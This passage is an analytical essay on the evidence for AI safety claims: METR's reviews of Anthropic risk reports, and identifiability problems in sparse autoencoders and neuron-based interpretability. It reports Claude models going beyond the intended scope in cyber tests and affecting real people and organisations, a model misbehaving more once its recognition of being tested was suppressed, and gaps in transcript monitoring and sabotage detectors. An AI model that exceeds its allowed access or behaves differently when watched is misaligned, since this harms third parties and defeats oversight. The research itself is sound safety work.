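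METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July 2026, but more because of the models' limited capabilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without new tests of the models.

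Their reasoning resembles the problem of the sealed device, whose readings determine only the product of two strengths. The chance that a model causes a catastrophe is roughly the chance that it is able to, times the chance that it tries if it is able, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. With invented numbers, three very different models have the same risk:

| Why the risk is low | Able | Tries if able | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if a successor is certainly able |
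|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Alignment | 1 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Strong safeguards | 1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A record without catastrophes can't show whether a model's risk is low because of its limited capability or because of what it is inclined to do. It is also weak evidence that the risk is low, since a model with a 10% annual risk would have a clean first year 90% of the time. The reason for low risk matters when developers use the record to predict how safe the next model will be. If risk is low mainly because of limited capability, it could rise a hundredfold without any change in what the models are inclined to do.

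METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already agreed that risk from Claude Opus 4 was low partly because the model's capabilities were limited. It added that misaligned reasoning could have gone unnoticed in the evaluations.

The argument also depends on a reliable upper limit on capability, which is getting harder to establish. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the results didn't establish such a limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed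 the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

### Bad behaviour is ambiguous too

One clear violation refutes the claim that a model never breaks a rule, but it doesn't show why the model broke it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 access to the real internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, this implies a rate of roughly 11% to 35% for that task. It is weak evidence about the rate in ordinary use, where few tasks call for breaking into anything.

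In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model that would never knowingly attack a real system might behave this way, and so might one that doesn't care whether a system is real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration was the better explanation and later backed away from this claim.

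Evaluators could help distinguish these explanations by running the same task with increasingly clear evidence that the target is real. A model that had been misled should stop once the evidence is clear, while an indifferent one should continue. But the comparison would need a convincing imitation of a real system, and the model might still recognise it as a test.

A good record also depends on someone noticing the failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts used simple signs of internet access to select 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

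This makes many similar incidents unlikely, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 70% would do so about 24% of the time. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts also risks shared blind spots, as with reward models built on the same pretrained network.

### A limit on behaviour instead of a unique goal

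Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can still find failures, measure how a model responds to known changes in its input, and put an upper bound on how often it misbehaves under the tested conditions. Good behaviour in tests also rules out every hypothesis that predicts frequent, visible failures under those conditions, including many kinds of serious misalignment.

Safety may not require identifying a single inner goal either. One model might refuse to help with a cyberattack because it represents the harm to the victims, and another because training gave it a habit of refusing such requests. If both refuse in every situation they will meet, a company that only needs the refusals can ignore the difference. This applies Skalse and colleagues' condition for harmless ambiguity to behaviour. The hypotheses that survive the tests can differ, as long as each one is safe in use.

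This reply is strongest when a low rate of failure is tolerable. If 10,000 representative tests produce no failures, and this limits the failure rate to 0.03%, a model that performs a million tasks a day could still fail 300 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are badly formatted answers. If one failure could be catastrophic, the limit would have to be far lower to be useful, and no feasible number of ordinary tests could establish it.

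People who agree that current models behave well still disagree about how much this matters. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's models do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. But RohanS believes that existential risk from misalignment would exceed 10% even if every model anyone built did the same, because of the rare inputs on which they behave badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt doubts this in a reply and attributes most of the risk to systems that consistently have large unintended goals. Ordinary tests can detect such goals if the system acts on them openly, but a system that hides them during tests could pass as easily as an aligned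 one.

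## Extra assumptions, extra data, and the dispute over whether uniqueness is needed

When several answers fit the evidence, researchers can collect a new kind of evidence, as Rolland and colleagues did for rewards by observing experts in several environments. They can also add an assumption, as the training penalty does in the identifiable sparse autoencoder, or decide that their purpose doesn't require a unique answer. Researchers who study how language models work internally disagree about how often they need one.

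### Pairs of texts that differ in a few ways

An ordinary sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a whole activation. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) reconstruct only the difference between two activations. In their example, one text describes a pretty pink matte frame and the other an ugly grey metallic one, and both frames are round. Each text involves five concepts, but only three of them change, and the method doesn't need labels for which ones do.

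Suppose an activation is z = Ac, where c lists the strength of every concept and each column of A is a concept's direction. Subtracting one activation from the other removes every concept that has the same strength in both texts. The autoencoder reconstructs what remains, with a limit on the average number of concepts it can change per pair. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that every best solution recovers the true changes, apart from order and scale, under these conditions:

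- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there are no more of them than coordinates.
- For any two concepts that vary, some pairs of texts change the first without the second, and others change the second without the first.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.
- The researcher knows how many concepts vary and how many change in an average pair.

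Suppose each pair of texts differs in politeness or formality, but not both, and let p and q be the changes in politeness and formality. In the true description, only one coordinate changes per pair. In a mixed description, with coordinates p + q and p − q, both change, so a limit of one change per pair rules it out. If politeness and formality always change together, by unrelated amounts, both coordinates change in either description and the limit can't distinguish them.

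A steering vector can also be wrong when only one of the concepts ever changes alone. Suppose friendliness sometimes changes by itself, but flattery changes only when friendliness does. If f and s are the changes in friendliness and flattery, then the coordinates f + ts and s need exactly as many changes as f and s do, for any number t. The steering vector for friendliness is still correct, but the one for flattery becomes the true flattery direction minus t times the friendliness direction. A developer who used it to reduce flattery would also change the model's friendliness, by an amount the data don't determine.

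Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues say that researchers can make pairs by drawing any two texts at random, but this doesn't suit every concept. If two texts almost always differ at least slightly in tone, almost no pair will differ in another concept but match in tone. A yes-or-no concept stays the same in many pairs, but whenever it changes, it changes by the same amount, which violates the continuity condition. If two such concepts usually change together, each by +1 or −1, either the sum or the difference of their changes is zero, so a description that uses the sum and difference in place of the two concepts can need fewer changes than the true one. Random pairs work best for concepts that most texts lack and that vary in strength where they occur.

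The experiments used the last layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured how well the learned coordinates correlated with labelled concepts, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
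| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large in the first row, where the pairs were designed to change one concept at a time. On refusal, it is smaller than the variation between runs. These results support the theory where its conditions hold, but suggest that existing data on refusal don't meet those conditions well.

The steering results were also mixed. A vector that turned English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. But when the researchers made the dictionary larger than the number of varying concepts, steering became more accurate even though the identifiability score fell substantially.

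A researcher with a real model can label a sample of pairs to check whether two named concepts ever change separately. If they don't, the researcher can write pairs in which they do. This check doesn't work for concepts nobody has thought of.

### Selected collections and ordered dictionaries

Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use collections of text that each satisfy some condition on a concept, such as being in French. According to Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, this recovers the subspace that represents a concept, but only up to a linear transformation. Separating the individual concepts would then require pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. A researcher can check that each collection meets its condition by reading samples, but can't easily rule out other differences between the collections. If most of the French texts were legal documents, for example, the recovered subspace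 could mix language with subject.

Wang and colleagues introduced ordered sparse autoencoders to deal with the arbitrary order of dictionary entries. During training, the autoencoder reconstructs activations from only the entries before a random cut-off, so putting the most useful entries first improves reconstruction. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, for dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and have no negative weights, every best solution contains the true entries, in order of how often they are active.

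The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose the feature (1, 0) is active in 60% of activations and (0.8, 0.6) in the other 40%. The true dictionary and codes have a mean squared error of 0 when both entries are available and 0.4 when only the first is, which averages to 0.2 if the two cut-offs are equally likely. A dictionary whose first entry is halfway between the two features, (0.95, 0.32), reconstructs every activation with a squared error of 0.1 at either cut-off. Its training loss is therefore lower than the true dictionary's, even though its first entry matches neither feature.

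Training favors mixtures less when features point in unrelated directions, as in the artificial data that Wang and colleagues used. On that data, the ordered design raised the average similarity to the true entries from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, the order of its entries was more repeatable than in Matryoshka autoencoders, but its dictionary as a whole was less repeatable. Only the leading entries were more repeatable, up to a point between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of 4,096. A cautious user could refit with new seeds and keep only the entries that recur.

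### Neurons as ready-made axes

Some researchers now doubt that interpreting a network requires a learned dictionary, because individual neurons may be easier to understand than people had thought. A neuron is a unit in one of the network's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. It computes a number from the incoming activation and applies a non-linear function to it. The block then multiplies the result by a fixed vector and adds the product to the activation that the next layer receives.

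The non-linear function gives the neurons a special set of axes. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, and two neurons have inputs (1, −1). Their outputs are (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Engineers can reorder or rescale neurons and adjust the weights so that the network behaves as before, but in general they can't rotate them. They can confirm this from the network's design, without fitting anything. The argument doesn't extend to the activations passed between layers, where researchers usually look for refusal directions, because no such function acts on their separate coordinates.

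Fixed axes don't determine what a neuron does. In the small XOR network, the same neuron could count as an OR gate or an AND gate. Fixed axes also don't make different training runs produce the same neurons. Bricken and colleagues found only weak matches between the neurons of two networks trained with different seeds.

The main new evidence is about whether neurons have meanings that people can state. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, treating positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". This progression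 is sensible, but the more such links a judge accepts, the more neurons will seem to have a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

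Researchers can also test descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Given a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text makes the test fairly easy, since a vague description would often be enough. The researchers also switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations for each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

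inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the second test on 23 open models. With the same permitted rise in loss, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear description, a person can't follow 286,000 of them at once.

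### Naming the target, the interventions and the remaining ambiguity

Shruti Joshi led both the work on sparse shift autoencoders and the position paper on causal claims about language models. In the position paper, Joshi and colleagues want researchers to name the quantity they seek, the interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class their evidence leaves open. They use refusal as an example to show how these requirements change with the question.

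A probe may be able to predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse. This association doesn't show that the layer influences refusal, because an earlier layer might have caused both the activations and the refusal.

If researchers replace a model's activations and the refusal rate changes, they have evidence from an intervention, but only for the prompts they tested. The intervention might not work on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

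A counterfactual question concerns a single case. After a jailbreak has succeeded, for example, a researcher might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. Average effects aren't enough to determine the answer. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts before an intervention and 60 afterwards. The intervention might have turned 20 harmful answers into refusals, or it might have turned all 60 harmful answers into refusals and all 40 refusals into harmful answers.

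Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple edits to activations, because a researcher can run a network on the same prompt with the same random numbers, once with the edit and once without. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Counterfactual questions about concepts are harder to answer. For example, whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful depends on what else stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues leave open when editing activations can answer such questions.

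They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence. That judgment depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result is better evidence of unclear language than of false findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar demand in statistical terms, that researchers test each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

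The best argument for this approach is that it can predict failures. If a sparse shift autoencoder learned from pairs in which sentiment and topic always changed together, a developer who has done this analysis knows in advance that the sentiment vector may also change the topic, and knows which data to add. Without the analysis, the developer might find out only after the vector fails.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

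Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes a different standard. The company's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now chooses a practical safety goal and measures progress on a related task it can test today. It starts with the simplest methods and tries complex ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025) presented the change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* on 1 December 2025.

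The team's main example is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested raised its misbehaviour rate from 0% to about 8%. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The experiment showed that the 0% was misleading without requiring proof that the vector was unique.

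Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders supports its approach. The team spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately and sparsely, and feels it learned little from this about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. The team still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for.

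Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They regard the failed probes as an example, since the training data didn't determine which features should carry over. Google DeepMind recognises this danger and warns that a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do perfectly on a test and miss strategic deception. It also says that a central difficulty in suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested is ensuring that the change in behaviour isn't a side effect.

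The two sides therefore agree that researchers should look for rival explanations, but disagree about when. Joshi and colleagues would work out which explanations the evidence can't rule out before making a claim, while pragmatists would rather find out by trying the method on harder tasks. The pragmatists have a good reason, since the known guarantees depend on assumptions like exact reconstruction and linear concepts, which real models satisfy only roughly, if at all. But their approach can reveal only failures that someone thinks to test for.

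Others object to the emphasis on foreseeable benefits. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements.

### Recovering a family of features

A third view is that networks do have real features, but the data determine only a subspace or a family that contains them. Rajendran and colleagues proved a theorem of this form. In an artificial experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, autoencoders similarly recovered a plane but not the individual features within it.

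A family can be useful even if its members are not identifiable. Suppose the part of an activation that lies in some plane is (3, 4). A dictionary with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the readings 3 and 4. Another with entries (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) gives 4.8 and 1.4. The individual readings differ, but each pair has length 5. A researcher can therefore use either dictionary to measure how strongly the activation involves this plane, but not to determine which of two concepts is present.

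Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks can tolerate different amounts of ambiguity:

| Task | What the evidence has to determine |
|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | The representation up to a linear map and a shift |
| Steering | The subspace for a group of related concepts |
| Editing a particular piece of knowledge | Each individual direction, apart from order and scale |

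This view explains why runs disagree without implying that the features are imaginary. It helps most when the family is small. In GPT-2, though, the subspace of unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found takes up more than half of the available dimensions, so removing all of it would damage much else.

### Changing behaviour on familiar inputs

The pragmatic approach is best suited to making a model flatter users less in ordinary conversations. A developer can measure flattery with and without a steering vector. If the tests resemble the conversations people will have, and also measure the side effects that matter, any vector that passes is good enough.

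The results on steering agree. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that the output vectors of individual neurons steer open models about as well as trained vectors do. The larger sparse shift autoencoders also steered better but identified concepts less well.

Identifiability becomes more valuable as the inputs become less familiar. The English-to-French vector shows the possible benefit, because isolating the change of language let it carry over from occupations to household objects. But a developer can test directly whether a vector carries over if examples of the new inputs exist.

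### Detecting a rare danger

Suppose a company wants to detect when a model plans to sabotage its work, but has never observed a real case. It can train a model to behave this way and test detectors on that model. Two detectors might catch every planted case, even though one responds to the plan and the other to a writing style common to the training examples. Only the first would catch real sabotage expressed in a different style.

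Pragmatists can vary the wording, the model and the training method to expose the second detector. Analyzing the equivalence class adds a systematic way to search for rival detectors, which is to look for other features that all the planted cases share. Neither approach can guarantee that planted sabotage resembles real sabotage.

One approach based on the family view is to keep several detectors that fit the examples equally well and raise the alarm when any of them responds. If five detectors each missed 40% of real cases, and their misses were independent, all five would miss the same case about 1% of the time, but there could be up to five times as many false alarms. Detectors trained on the same examples probably share many of their misses, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

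Neurons may help where labelled examples are missing. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training a detector. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmful text is much easier to find and label than a hidden plan, so these results are weak evidence of how well neurons would detect sabotage. Switching off weak activations raised average loss only slightly, but rare dangers could still depend on those activations.

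### Certifying that something is absent

A claim that a model lacks something is harder to support because it has to hold for every way the model could represent that thing. For example, after unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, a model with hazardous cybersecurity knowledge answers fewer test questions correctly. This would happen if the knowledge were gone, but also if the model still had it and no longer used it on such questions. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who relied on the test score alone would have wrongly certified those models as safe. Trying to recover the knowledge is a better test, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that a different method would also fail.

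Removing a subspace is safer than removing one direction, because it removes every direction in the subspace. But it can miss concepts that the model doesn't represent linearly. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is present when they have the same sign. The average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the concept is present, so a method that subtracts one average from the other would find no direction to remove. The best linear probe classifies only three of the four combinations correctly, but a later layer could classify all four by multiplying the two coordinates.

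Neurons have one advantage over the features found by a sparse autoencoder: the network's design gives a complete list of them, so an inspector can look at every one, whereas a sparse autoencoder can leave out a feature. Descriptions of neurons are still incomplete, because they depend on the text that researchers used to produce them. If that text doesn't contain a rare trigger for misbehaviour, such as a particular 12-digit number, the descriptions may not mention it. Several neurons might also together represent something that none of them represents alone. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that an original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen, and accuracy on ordinary text isn't enough for that.

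Certifying that something is absent requires every explanation that fits the evidence to imply its absence, but it doesn't require a unique explanation. The Alignment Auditor infers a range of plausible rewards, so an auditor could use its method to check that every reward in the range, and not just the average, gives almost no weight to some harmful feature. This check would cover only harms that the auditor had included among the features.
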